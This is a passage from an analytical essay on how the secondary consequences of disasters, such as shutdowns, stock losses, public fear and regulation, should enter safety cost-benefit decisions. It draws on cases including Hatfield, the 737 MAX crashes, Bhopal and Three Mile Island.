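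The threshold is uncertain. The top group contains only two firms, and in the middle group the competitors' losses after 30 days were not statistically significant. The averages are also inconsistent. Firms in the full sample lost 1.2% on average, but each of the three groups lost at least 3.1%, which is impossible if the groups make up the sample.

Competitors don't always benefit when a disaster kills fewer than ten people, either. In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, and killed seven people in the Chicago area. Burns and colleagues cite an estimate by Mitchell that shareholders of Johnson & Johnson, which made Tylenol, lost $2.11 billion and that other makers of non-prescription medicines lost about $4.06 billion. The combined loss was nearly $900 million per death, more than five times the figure for chemical explosions. A poisoner could have tampered with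 almost any company's capsules, so buyers and investors had good reason to worry about every brand.

### Four disasters compared

Four famous cases cover a much wider range of death tolls. For each case, the table gives the best-known estimate of one major secondary cost, not the total.

| Event | Direct deaths | Main reaction | Estimated cost | Cost per direct death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatfield rail crash, 2000 | 4 | Speed restrictions across the British network | £580 million | £145 million |
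| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Worldwide grounding | $18.6 billion | $54 million |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | About 3,000 | Travellers drove instead of flying | 353 to 2,300 road deaths | 0.1 to 0.8 road deaths |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | At least 3,800 | Fall in the owner's shares, new safety laws | $1 billion to shareholders | Up to $260,000 |

The secondary cost per death falls as the number of deaths rises from Hatfield to the 737 MAX crashes to Bhopal, whereas it would have to rise to justify extra weight for large disasters. But these cases are famous because of their aftermath, and the comparison leaves out small accidents that had none. If one in a thousand four-death accidents leads to a £580 million response and the rest lead to none, the average secondary cost of a four-death accident, S(4), is only £580,000.

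The monetary figures aren't equivalent either. The Hatfield figure comes from Railtrack, which owned the track, and is mostly compensation to train companies, so it is partly a transfer between businesses. Railway Gazette reported in January 2001 that Railtrack expected to pay £400 million in such compensation. The trade magazine Passenger Transport later put these payments at £1 billion. Other losses did not appear in Railtrack's accounts. According to Hansard (2000), passengers had a £50 million compensation scheme, but businesses that had lost trade received no direct payments.

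Even Bhopal's death toll is disputed. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) gives at least 3,800 immediate deaths. *Learning from the past to plan for the future* gives 8,000 to 10,000 on the night of the leak and more than 25,000 by 1994, while *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* gives up to 30,000. At 25,000 deaths, the shareholders' loss is $40,000 per death.

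### What people learn from an accident

On 17 October 2000, a train derailed on a broken rail at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring 70. The derailment caused far more disruption than a collision between two trains at Ladbroke Grove in west London a year earlier, which killed 31. The Ladbroke Grove crash led to a long public inquiry and new equipment to stop trains from passing red signals, but the rest of the network kept running at normal speed.

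The difference was that inspectors then found the same type of cracking elsewhere, in rails of various ages and steels, including some less than a year old, as Railway Gazette reported at the time. Before Hatfield, only two people had died in derailments caused by broken rails since 1967, so the risk had seemed slight. Railtrack couldn't tell which rails were safe, so it imposed hundreds of speed restrictions while it checked them, and some journeys took four times as long.

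This was a reasonable inference from a small accident, although the response may have gone too far. Passenger Transport describes "unprecedented risk aversion" at Railtrack, which was already under heavy political pressure after the earlier crashes at Southall and Ladbroke Grove. If those crashes made the company more cautious, part of the cost of Hatfield should be attributed to them. S(N) then depends on earlier accidents, so an analyst can't estimate it from one accident at a time.

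The two 737 MAX crashes show this even more clearly, because the one with fewer deaths had a much larger effect. The first, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. Regulators issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying. The second, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157, and within days regulators around the world grounded the whole fleet. American regulators kept their order in place for 20 months.

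After one crash, people could still blame poor maintenance or an unlucky crew. A second crash of the same new model within five months, with a similar flight path, made a design fault much more likely. In both crashes, flight-control software had responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. After the first crash, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration had already estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. Grounding the fleet in late 2018 would have been a better response to the same evidence and would have saved the 157 people killed in the second crash.

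In January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion for its airline customers. The second crash triggered the grounding but probably would not have done so without the first, so it makes little sense to divide the cost between them. The exponent model would treat the crashes as separate accidents and give the first more weight.

### Blame and the ability to pay

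Perceived mismanagement mattered in the study of 108 events, and it was common in these cases. But blame leads to a large cost only if someone can make the responsible organisation pay or its customers can leave.

A pesticide plant at Bhopal, in central India, leaked more than 40 tons of toxic gas. Union Carbide, an American company, owned most of the plant and eventually paid $470 million in compensation. Broughton attributes this sum partly to serious underestimates of how many people were exposed and how badly their health was harmed. Even if none of the money had gone to the injured, who far outnumbered the dead, it would have come to about $124,000 for each of 3,800 deaths. Union Carbide's market value fell by 27% in the first month, from $3.5 billion to $2.5 billion, and according to Marcus, Bromiley and Goodman its shares began to recover within 90 trading days.

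If every death had cost the company $164 million, as in the later sample of explosions, most of which involved firms from rich countries, the 3,800 deaths would have cost it $623 billion, about 180 times its value. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their loss per death has to fall once the toll is high enough. The figure in the table is low because of this limit and the small settlement, so it isn't evidence that the disaster did little harm.

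The secondary consequences of Bhopal also reached well beyond Union Carbide. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found that shares in other chemical firms fell, though less for those that had disclosed more about their environmental record. The United States passed a law in 1986 that required companies to plan for emergencies and tell the public which chemicals they used. India passed an Environment Protection Act the same year and, according to *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India*, several further laws on hazardous waste and chemical accidents. Large chemical companies announced that they would apply the same safety standards everywhere (*The export of hazardous industries in 2015*).

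These reforms cost money and presumably prevented some accidents, but nobody has a reliable figure for either. If they worked well, the secondary consequences of the worst disaster in the table could include a large benefit. That would be a reason to give large disasters less weight, at least for the part of S(N) that consists of regulation.

Railtrack was easier to punish than Union Carbide because its contracts required it to compensate train companies for delays. On 7 October 2001 it went into administration, the British procedure for a company that can't pay its debts. The Hatfield crash was only one cause. The National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004) also lists years of underinvestment, the loss of engineering skills, and a project to modernise a main line whose cost rose from £2.1 billion to about £8 billion. Spending on the network in 2008–09 was still forecast to be 30% higher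 than before the crash, but much of that money was for overdue replacement of old track and equipment, so attributing it all to Hatfield would count neglected repairs as damage from the accident.

The delays lasted longer than most accounts of the crash suggest. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fifty-Third Report*, on services in 2006–07, said that performance had only just returned to its level before Hatfield. Even at that level, delays cost passengers about £1 billion a year in lost time. If, to take an invented figure, delays had been 10% worse for five years, passengers would have lost time worth another £500 million, nearly as much as Railtrack's entire estimate.

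### What people turn to instead

Some reactions to a disaster kill people by moving them to a more dangerous alternative. After the Hatfield rail crash, Railway Gazette warned that disruption would send passengers back to the roads, where more than twice as many people died on an average day as had died in the crash. After September 11, many Americans avoided flying, and those who drove instead took a much greater risk.

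*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in the five previous years, and attributed 353 extra deaths to people driving instead of flying. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths. *Driving Fatalities After 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) used a regression that allowed for weather, road conditions and existing trends. It estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times the monthly average in Gigerenzer's first estimate, and up to 2,300 in total.

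The estimates differ because each depends on how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks. About 42,000 Americans died in traffic in 2001, so a 2% error in that baseline changes the result by more than 800 deaths. Researchers also disagree about the explanation. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su et al., 2009) found an increase in traffic deaths and impaired driving in the Northeast, the region closest to the attacks in New York, and suggested stress as a cause. If that is right, some of the deaths were secondary consequences of the attacks but were not caused by people avoiding planes.

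At an illustrative $8 million per death, 353 to 2,300 deaths amount to a loss of $2.8 billion to $18 billion. This is a small part of the attacks' consequences, which also included wars and a permanent increase in airport security. The extra driving probably had more to do with the method of attack than with the number of victims. If the attackers had killed 3,000 people without using planes, Americans would have had less reason to avoid flying.

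In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found that people took fewer trains afterwards but did not drive more, and fatal road accidents did not increase. He suggested that this was because Spain has less of a car culture than the United States. Spain had also lived with terrorism for decades, so the attack may have carried less signal value.

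The 737 MAX grounding was expensive but probably caused few deaths of this kind, because most passengers could fly safely on another type of airliner. Japan's idle reactors were a worse case, because households had to either pay higher bills or heat their homes less.

### Where extra weight is most plausible

The death toll still has some value for predicting secondary consequences. In all five versions of the model by Burns and colleagues, more casualties were associated with more coverage, and after chemical explosions each casualty added to the loss in the first few days. Where courts award compensation for each victim, the death toll also predicts the total reasonably well. Coverage, losses and compensation can all grow with the number of deaths without growing faster than it does.

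A regulator who wants to predict a shutdown would do better to ask whether the same fault may exist elsewhere than to count the deaths. A cracked rail or a flawed flight-control program can affect a whole network or fleet, even if few people died when it was discovered. Lost revenue and legal costs also depend on who will be blamed and whether customers can leave. To estimate further deaths, the regulator has to know what people will use instead.

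The argument for extra weight is strongest in industries where small accidents are so frequent and familiar that S(1) is close to zero, but a high death toll can still surprise people. Aviation is a plausible example. Light aircraft crashes typically kill several hundred Americans a year, mostly one or two at a time, and rarely lead to more than an investigation, whereas an airliner crash may ground a fleet. Nuclear power is closer to the other extreme, because a reactor accident that kills one person, or nobody, can change national policy.

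## Should the costs of public reaction count against a hazard?

Preventing a reactor accident also prevents the closures that would have followed it, which is a reason to count those closures among the harms that a safety measure averts. But people choose how to react to an accident, and whether the closures should count may depend on how well people judge the danger. If they misjudge it, correcting them might cost less than preventing the accident. If they judge it correctly, closing the industry may leave them better off than keeping it open, in which case the closure is hardly a harm.

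### When people are wrong about the danger

The argument for counting a mistaken reaction is that it harms people even if the beliefs behind it are wrong. If Japan's shutdowns were an error, people still died in colder homes as a result, and few of them had any say in the decision. A regulator who can foresee such deaths and leaves them out is ignoring an effect of the accident. Kasperson and colleagues similarly argue that conventional cost-benefit analysis omits the higher-order impacts of some events and so greatly underestimates their overall risk. They describe social amplification as a corrective that brings the technical estimate of risk closer to the full one.

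The claim that there is no "true" risk apart from the social response makes it hard to see what a mistaken reaction would be. Suppose a rumour spreads that a harmless food additive causes cancer, and shoppers stop buying the food. Farmers go bankrupt, but the additive still doesn't cause cancer. An analyst who combined the bankruptcies and the cancer risk into one measure of risk would find that the additive had become more dangerous, which would seem to confirm the shoppers' fear. A harmful additive and a false rumour also need different remedies, since changing the recipe won't help if the additive was harmless.

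The best reply for Kasperson and colleagues is that real cases are rarely so clear-cut. Experts often disagree, and their estimates can depend on assumptions that other people may reasonably reject. It therefore makes sense to call a reaction mistaken only when the evidence clearly contradicts the claims behind it.

### How a false alarm can sustain itself

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how many people can come to share such a mistake. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a dramatic event, someone with little information may adopt the beliefs of the people around them, which is reasonable because the others may know more. Someone else may privately doubt the danger but keep quiet for fear of disapproval. Both responses make the alarm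 more common in public conversation. Examples then come to mind more easily, and more people come to share the alarm. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade.

The public response to a hazard can depend on the first news reports. If they describe minor contamination at a waste site, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish and anxiety never builds. People who know better tend to keep quiet if the first reports describe a disaster. The same site and public can therefore end up with no response or a huge clean-up, so S(N) depends partly on luck. Kuran and Sunstein argue that even 80% support among Americans for a clean-up programme wouldn't show that it would please a majority, because some supporters may be hiding their doubts and others may never have heard the contrary evidence.

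A government that counts the costs of such fears will sometimes spend money on trivial risks when the same money could save more people elsewhere. Kuran and Sunstein report that American rules on steering columns and space heaters cost $100,000 per life saved, while rules on some carcinogens cost well over $10 million. At those prices, moving $10 million from the carcinogen rules to the heater rules would save about 100 people instead of one. Kuran and Sunstein attribute part of the gap to cascades. They acknowledge that Heinzerling, another legal scholar, is sceptical of the data behind these comparisons.

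Counting the costs of public reaction can also give people a reason to cause alarm. Kuran and Sunstein use the term *availability entrepreneurs* for people who try to start cascades that serve their own agendas, whether they are activists, officials or companies. If a regulator spends more on whatever frightens people most, a company that wants its rival restricted can benefit from spreading fear. The regulator is a little like a family deciding whether to pay a ransom, which may be the best way to save this hostage but may also lead to more kidnappings. A strict rule against counting mistaken fear would weaken the incentive, but it would not prevent the losses from the current scare.

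Some American states have tried to make people pay for the false alarms they start. By 1999, twelve had laws that let producers sue over false statements about their products, mostly perishable foods. The producer usually had to show that the speaker knew the statement was false. Texas beef producers sued the television host Oprah Winfrey and lost, apparently because there was no evidence that she had knowingly said anything false. These laws probably apply to few real scares, since most people who pass on a false alarm believe it.

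Kuran and Sunstein concede that cascades can also do good. A serious hazard may get no attention because each person who worries about it expects ridicule, and a noisy campaign can get them to speak up. They mention second-hand smoke, which few people considered a health hazard in the 1970s. They thought that many Americans had since come to seriously exaggerate the risk, and cited a 1998 court ruling against a government report on it. An appeals court vacated that ruling in 2002 on procedural grounds, and in 2006 the U.S. Surgeon General concluded that no level of exposure is free of risk. People may have overestimated the risk in 1999, but the example shows how hard it is to identify a mistaken fear while the evidence is still coming in.

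### Is it cheaper to change people's minds?

If a fear is mistaken, the obvious remedy is to correct it. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Wolff considers this remedy for Britain's railways. About 1,000 people were asked how many passengers die in train accidents each year, and their average guess, excluding extreme answers, was 99. The true figure was about six. The railways had recently spent around £585 million on equipment to stop trains from colliding after passing red lights, at a cost of £5 million to £20 million per life saved. Even supporters of a more complete system, priced at £3.6 billion or more, admitted that it would cost nearly £100 million per passenger saved.

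British regulators normally valued preventing one death at a little over £1 million, and about 3,500 people a year were dying on the roads. Many analysts conclude that spending so much on trains is irrational. Wolff replies that this follows only if safety spending is meant solely to reduce objective risk. Fear is bad in itself and can make someone's life worse every day even if the feared accident never happens, so a government might reasonably spend money to relieve it.

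The analysts can answer that information would relieve the fear at much lower cost, but Wolff doubts it. Campaigns to change attitudes are expensive and rarely have more than a marginal effect, and the public distrusts almost everyone who might run one. He thinks the cheapest way to reduce anxiety may be to spend huge sums on almost useless safety devices, though he takes no final view on what regulators should do. His main point is that advocates of education tend to assume it is the cheaper remedy, when that is an empirical question.

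Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposes a way to include fear in the calculation without letting it dominate the result. American agencies already value minor ailments by predicting how many days of headache or coughing a rule would prevent and multiplying by a value per day, taken from interviews about what people would pay to avoid them. Adler would do the same with "fear-days". Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people near a plant each spend 50 days a year in fear, at $20 a day. The fear then costs $100 million a year, and a measure that halved the fear would be worth up to $50 million a year even if it did not improve safety.

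Adler argues that, on this view, the public's perception of a risk should not determine regulation, because fear is only one effect on welfare among many. The proposal is a good answer to anyone who thinks fear is too vague to count, but it doesn't remove the problem of incentives, because a group that spreads fear also increases the number of fear-days. Kuran and Sunstein make the related objection that if the risk is imaginary, a rule that calms people only repairs psychological damage that the cascade caused. The rule still benefits the people it calms, but preventing the cascade would have been better. A useless device also reassures people only as long as they overrate it, and if they learn the truth, they may distrust the government for years.

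It also matters whose response needs to change. After the Hatfield crash, passengers switched from trains to cars, and by one estimate this may have caused as many as five extra road deaths in the first month, one more than the crash killed. Sunstein blamed people for overreacting to a small risk. Wolff disagrees, arguing that the speed restrictions had made trains so unreliable that driving was a rational choice. If he is right, the rail industry's response needed to change, and a campaign to tell passengers how safe trains are would have achieved very little. Wolff points out that companies and regulators can have reasons to be too cautious, since they want to avoid blame for the next accident but don't answer for deaths elsewhere.

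A regulator can compare preventing an accident with reducing the public's reaction to it. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of direct harm and provoke a mistaken reaction costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $11 million a year, of which $10 million comes from the reaction. A safety device that prevents the accident for $6 million a year is worth buying if the reaction counts, and far too expensive if it doesn't. The regulator could instead prepare a plan for informing the public, at $1 million a year. The total expected cost would then be $4 million a year if the plan cut the cost of the reaction by 80%, but $10 million if it cut it by only 20%. Since the total with the device is $6 million, the plan is better only if it cuts the cost of the reaction by more than 60%.

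A regulator can count only the part of a mistaken public reaction that would remain after a reasonable effort to change it. This is more sensible than counting all of the reaction or none of it, but the regulator has to show some evidence of how much such an effort would achieve.

### Who decides which fears are mistaken?

Kuran and Sunstein want to protect civil servants from sudden public demands for action. Their proposals include peer review of risk assessments and a government website where anyone could check the evidence on a risk. But the economists Viscusi and Gayer give examples in which behavioural and political biases affected government policy too. Insulating an agency from public pressure may help it resist false alarms, but it may also let the agency ignore a real hazard for longer.

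People can also disagree with the experts without being wrong about any fact. Kuran and Sunstein say that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, the government would not necessarily have to start with bicycles. People may care about how a risk arises as well as how many people it kills, and their judgments deserve respect if they rest on accurate information and hold up under careful thought. Wolff gives the example of house fires, which can be caused by rodents, careless electricians or arsonists. Many people would want to stop the arsonists first, even if fixing the wiring saved more lives per pound.

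Someone who thinks that 99 passengers a year die in train crashes is wrong by a factor of about 16. But if they learn the true figure and still want to spend more per life saved on trains than on cars, because train passengers can do nothing to protect themselves, they aren't making the same kind of mistake. A regulator who excluded their concern as an error would be overruling their values.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, think that values and beliefs about risk are harder to separate than this suggests. They argue that disputes over risk are partly disputes about which cultural vision the law should endorse. They admit that expert cost-benefit analysis could help keep this divisive conflict out of the law, which they consider perhaps the best defence of Sunstein's programme. Those who want democratic control instead face what they say is a difficult task, devising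 procedures that are rational and also respect people with different worldviews.

### The Supreme Court and fear at Three Mile Island

American courts faced a version of this dispute after the accident at Three Mile Island. Metropolitan Edison owned two reactors there. Unit 1 was already shut down for refuelling when Unit 2 failed, and the NRC ordered the company to keep Unit 1 shut until the commission could determine whether it was safe. The commission also invited views on whether it should consider psychological harm. People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of local residents, replied that a restart would cause severe psychological damage to people nearby and seriously harm the stability and cohesion of their communities. The commission decided not to take evidence on these claims.

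PANE sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental impact of actions that significantly affect the human environment. In May 1982, an appeals court ruled for PANE and held that psychological health deserves the same recognition as other aspects of health, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *People Against Nuclear Energy v. NRC* (1982). The dissenting opinion in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* objected that the commission would now have to assess how people perceive and react to a risk rather than the risk itself.

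In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Justice Rehnquist wrote that although the act has broad goals of health and welfare, Congress chose to pursue them by protecting the physical environment. An agency therefore has to assess only harms with a reasonably close causal connection to a physical change. Restarting Unit 1 would release low-level radiation, increase fog and put warm water into the Susquehanna River. The commission had considered these effects and the risk of an accident. But "a risk of an accident is not an effect on the physical environment", and the Court held that the causal chain was too long because the residents' distress would come from the risk and their perception of it.

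The Court added that the severity of the harm made no difference. It also did not matter that PANE's members had just lived through a real accident, because the act does not provide remedies for past accidents.

The justices decided only what one statute obliged the commission to study. They did not find the residents' fear unreasonable or their suffering unimportant, and they did not say how an agency should value fear if it chose to consider it. The Court's test also seems to allow for psychological harm that a physical change causes directly. If smoke or noise from a new facility made its neighbours depressed, for instance, the harm would not depend on anyone's perception of a risk.

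Legal commentators mostly accepted the outcome. Volger (1984), in *The Supreme Court as Guardian of the Environment*, argued that the Court had made environmental review more effective by keeping broad disputes about public fear out of it. Dougherty (1983) found no serious fault with the result but thought the opinion left questions unresolved and might do little to clarify the law.

Requiring a close link to a physical change is a workable way to limit how much an agency must study, but it would be a poor way to estimate what an accident costs, because nearly all secondary consequences depend on how someone perceives a risk. The estimate would leave out boycotts, residents' distress, and plant closures such as that of Unit 1, which restarted in 1985, more than six years after the accident at the neighboring reactor.

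### When people are right about the danger

A severe reaction to an accident can also be correct, unlike the reactions considered so far, because an accident is evidence about the risk. In an example with invented figures, an industry produces benefits worth $10 billion a year after its ordinary costs, and an accident would cost $1,000 billion. Regulators think there is a 10% chance that the industry is unsafe and averages one accident every 50 years, and a 90% chance that it averages only one every 1,000 years. Within a year, an accident happens.

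An accident in any given year has a probability of 2% if the industry is unsafe and 0.1% if it is safe. Bayes' rule then gives

P(unsafe, given an accident) = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 0.0020 / 0.0029 ≈ 69%

The expected accident rate is the average of the two possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. It rises about fivefold, from 0.29% a year to 1.4%.

| | Before the accident | After the accident |
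|---|---|---|
| Chance that the industry is unsafe | 10% | 69% |
| Expected accident rate per year | 0.29% | 1.4% |
| Expected accident losses per year | $2.9 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Benefits per year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Net value of staying open, per year | $7.1 billion | −$4.1 billion |

The industry seemed worth running before the accident, but closing it afterwards saves $4.1 billion a year more than it costs. The public's reaction is therefore a net benefit and should reduce S(N). An analyst who looked only at the lost output would report that the reaction cost $10 billion a year, and might add this to S(N). The accident did not make the industry more dangerous. If the industry was unsafe, it had been unsafe all along, and without the accident regulators would have unknowingly let it keep running at a loss.

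Only the part of a reaction that goes beyond what the evidence supports, or is directed at the wrong target, is a net loss. There is still a 31% chance that the industry is safe, in which case it is worth $9 billion a year even after allowing for accidents. If an inspection could reliably settle the question, the government could close the industry for a year, inspect it, and reopen it if it proved safe. Society would then regain, on average, 31% of $9 billion, or $2.8 billion a year. Permanent closure without inspection gives up that amount, so its excess cost is $2.8 billion a year after the first year, minus the cost of inspecting, rather than $10 billion.

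A reaction can also be the right size but aimed at the wrong industry. If voters force the government to close a different industry that uses the same frightening chemical much more safely, the loss of that industry is a real harm caused by the accident. After an actual disaster, much of the work is deciding which plants or products share the fault.

The right response also depends on the industry's history, so an accident that justifies closing a new industry can be too little evidence for closing an old one. If the same industry had run for 50 years without an accident before this one, that record would already have lowered the chance that it was unsafe from 10% to about 4%. The accident would then raise it only to 46%. Expected accident losses would be about $9.7 billion a year, slightly less than the benefits, so keeping the industry open would be narrowly better.

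### What an accident teaches

The knowledge gained from an accident is a secondary benefit, and in this example it can be given a dollar value. If regulators would otherwise have kept the industry open for another 20 years, learning the truth now saves them about $82 billion, without discounting later years. That is only about 8% of the $1,000 billion the accident cost. The view that a smaller AI disaster could prevent a larger one uses similar reasoning, and depends just as much on how the costs of the two disasters compare.

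People can often learn the same lesson before anyone dies, from a near miss, a failed test or an engineer's warning. If one of these would have come soon anyway, the accident's only benefit is the time it saved.

Someone also has to learn the lesson and act on it. According to Kasperson and colleagues, amplification can trigger changes that reduce a risk, and attenuation can prevent them. An accident that draws little attention may therefore cause direct harm without anyone learning from it, so a calm public response isn't always a sign of good policy.

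The value of learning grows more slowly than the number of accidents. In the example, a second accident the next year would raise the chance that the industry is unsafe from 69% to 98%, and a third could hardly raise it further. An analyst comparing one large accident with many small ones should therefore not count the full value of the lesson for each small accident.

### Counting each loss once

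The same example shows how easily an analyst can count a harm twice. The accident raises the expected losses from future accidents to $14.1 billion a year, and closing the industry sacrifices $10 billion a year in output. Adding these together would give $24.1 billion, but society can't suffer both losses, because closing the industry prevents the future accidents.

Some double counting happens because the same loss appears in several sets of figures. A fall in a company's share price is largely investors' estimate of its future losses, so an analyst who has counted the fall should not also add the lost sales. When Japan's power companies bought more fuel and raised their rates, the higher bills were mostly the same fuel cost passed on to households. A house near a feared plant may sell for less because the buyer expects to be anxious there. If the analyst has already counted that anxiety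 in fear-days, adding the fall in the house's value counts it again.

Weights on deaths raise the same problem. Wolff explains that Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, has doubled the value of preventing a death from cancer because people dread the disease. Adding fear-days for people who live with a cancer risk could then count part of that dread twice. Wolff also reports that the rail industry has given extra weight to accidents with several deaths by using a higher value per death, so one crash that kills four people counts as significantly worse than four crashes that kill one each. If the higher value stands for disruption and lost confidence, an analyst who uses it should not also add the cost of delays and of passengers who stay away.

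Transfers require a different correction, because one firm's gain offsets part of another's loss. Suppose that after an accident, customers move $100 million of orders from one firm to its rival. The first firm's profit falls by $30 million. The rival's rises by only $25 million, because its costs are higher, and customers lose $10 million worth of time through slower deliveries. Society's net loss is $15 million, less than a sixth of the first firm's lost sales. If the first firm's product really was more dangerous, the customers are also safer, and the switch may be a net gain.

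The transfer still hurts the people who lose from it. A worker who loses a job at one firm may not get one at its rival, and the rival's profits don't cancel the harm of a period of unemployment. A government may also want to compensate the losers even when society as a whole has lost little.

Whether a loss is a transfer can depend on whose interests the regulator counts. Wolff mentions that a country with a poor safety record may lose business to better-regulated countries. For the world, most of that loss is a transfer, but a national regulator who counts only domestic losses will see all of it as a cost. The Vacherin recall would have been largely a transfer of this kind if French cheese-makers had gained the sales their Swiss rivals lost, but the French lost sales too.

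## How can secondary consequences enter a safety decision?

After deciding which losses to count, a regulator still has to weigh them against the price of a safety measure. In an invented example, a measure would halve the frequency of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year. The measure's annual value is the cost of the accident multiplied by the fall in frequency, 0.0005. If the accident causes only $1 billion of direct harm, the measure is worth $0.5 million a year. If the accident also brings $10 billion of expected secondary costs, the measure is worth $5.5 million a year.

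At $3 million a year, the regulator should buy the measure only if the secondary costs count, so the decision depends almost entirely on the $10 billion figure. An analyst can estimate such a figure using a multiplier that rises with the size of the accident, a fixed charge per accident, or an event tree, which lists the possible responses with their probabilities and costs.

### Formulas and event trees

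A multiplier is the easiest method to use because the analyst needs to know only how large the accident is. The exponent model works this way, but it adds nothing if nobody dies and a large sum only if many people do. With the values that the NRC's advisers proposed in 1980, an exponent of 1.2 and $5 million per equivalent death, the extra weight reaches $10 billion at about 730 early deaths.

A fixed charge adds the same sum to the cost of every accident of a certain kind, such as any that damages a reactor core. It applies even when nobody dies, and a government could collect it from the company responsible. But the charge is the same for an accident the public forgets within a week as for one that closes an industry. And because it does not rise with the death toll, it adds proportionally more weight to small accidents than to large ones.

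Engineers use event trees to study how a failure becomes an accident. They start with the failure, such as a burst pipe, and ask at each branch whether the next safeguard works. The tree can extend past the accident, with branches for what regulators, courts and customers might do. The probability of each path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the expected secondary cost is the sum of each path's probability times its secondary cost.

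Slovic and colleagues rejected every function of the number of deaths, N, because such functions ignore signal value. They preferred even a crude event tree. Such a tree may also be badly wrong, but critics can see which branch they disagree with and argue about it, which they can't do when the secondary consequences are represented only by an exponent of 1.2 on N.

They illustrated the point by contrasting Three Mile Island with an accident at the Ginna nuclear plant near Rochester, New York. In January 1982, a tube in one of Ginna's steam generators burst and some radioactive steam escaped. The company declared an emergency, but the core stayed intact and the plant was running again within months. Neither accident caused any early deaths, so the exponent model gives them the same weight, even though Three Mile Island had a much larger aftermath.

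The differences between the two accidents suggest that a tree should have branches for whether the core melts, whether the operators understand what is happening, whether officials contradict each other or tell people to leave, as they did in 1979, and whether other plants might have the same fault. The burst tube at Ginna was a known type of failure, whereas the staff at Three Mile Island misread the state of their reactor for hours. Two cases can't show how much each of these differences mattered. Ginna also came less than three years after Three Mile Island, so companies and officials had recent experience of a nuclear emergency.

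### Working through one decision

A simple tree for the accident in the opening example might start with a 40% chance that the accident seems to reveal a fault in other plants. If it does, the regulator is equally likely to close those plants for a few months, at a cost of $10 billion, or for years, at a cost of $40 billion. If the fault seems to be local, there is no lasting response. Each kind of closure therefore has a 20% chance, and the expected secondary cost is 0.2 × $10 billion + 0.2 × $40 billion, or $10 billion.

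The table shows how the value of the measure, in millions of dollars a year, changes with the two probabilities.

| Chance that the fault seems shared | Long closure 10% likely if shared | Long closure 50% likely if shared | Long closure 90% likely if shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.75 | 2.35 |
| 40% | 3.10 | 5.50 | 7.90 |
| 80% | 5.70 | 10.50 | 15.30 |

At $3 million a year, the measure is too expensive in every case in the top row but worth buying in all the others. The regulator can therefore decide without knowing exactly how likely a long closure is, but needs a fair idea of whether other plants would seem to share the fault. Engineers can partly answer that before an accident by checking how many plants use the same valves or software.

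An analyst can also base the probabilities on past accidents. Fuhrmann's database contains nearly 75 nuclear accidents. If only Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to a lasting slump in construction, the rate is less than 3%. With a 3% chance of a $40 billion loss and no other response, the measure would be worth $1.1 million a year. That is probably too low, since most accidents in the database were much less serious than one that does $1 billion of direct harm. But it is a useful check when an analyst has built the whole tree around Three Mile Island because everyone remembers it.

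One safety measure can also reduce the value of another. If the regulator agreed on inspection rules in advance and this cut the chance of a long closure from 50% to 10%, the expected loss would fall by $4.8 million a year. Halving the frequency of the accident would then be worth $3.1 million a year instead of $5.5 million, because each accident would do less secondary harm.

### Swiss aversion factors

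*KATARISK*, a national risk assessment by the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS), compares 22 hazards, from avalanches to sports injuries. It sorts events into five classes by damage, from everyday accidents to the largest disasters, and multiplies the expected losses in each class by an *aversion factor* of 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100, respectively.

| Hazard | Without aversion, million francs a year | With aversion, million francs a year | Increase |
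|---|---|---|---|
| Road accidents | 12,203 | 12,203 | None |
| Earthquakes | 212 | 7,460 | 35 times |
| Nuclear accidents | 118 | 1,546 | 13 times |
| Chemical accidents | 125 | 190 | 1.5 times |
| All 22 hazards | 25,731 | 48,190 | 1.9 times |

The factors make the total risk from disasters (everything above the everyday class) about 16 times larger. Road accidents are about 100 times as costly as nuclear accidents without the factors, but only eight times as costly with them. BABS treats the weighted figures as the proper basis for planning civil protection, but also publishes the unweighted ones so readers can see how much the factors matter.

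The results do not fit an explanation based on public reaction. Earthquakes get a larger increase than nuclear accidents, although no industry is responsible for earthquakes that a government could close or sue. Even the risk from meteorites rises, from about 1 million francs a year to 78 million. The steps between classes are also a problem, because an event just above the line between the second and third classes counts more than three times as much as one just below it, even if the damage is almost the same.

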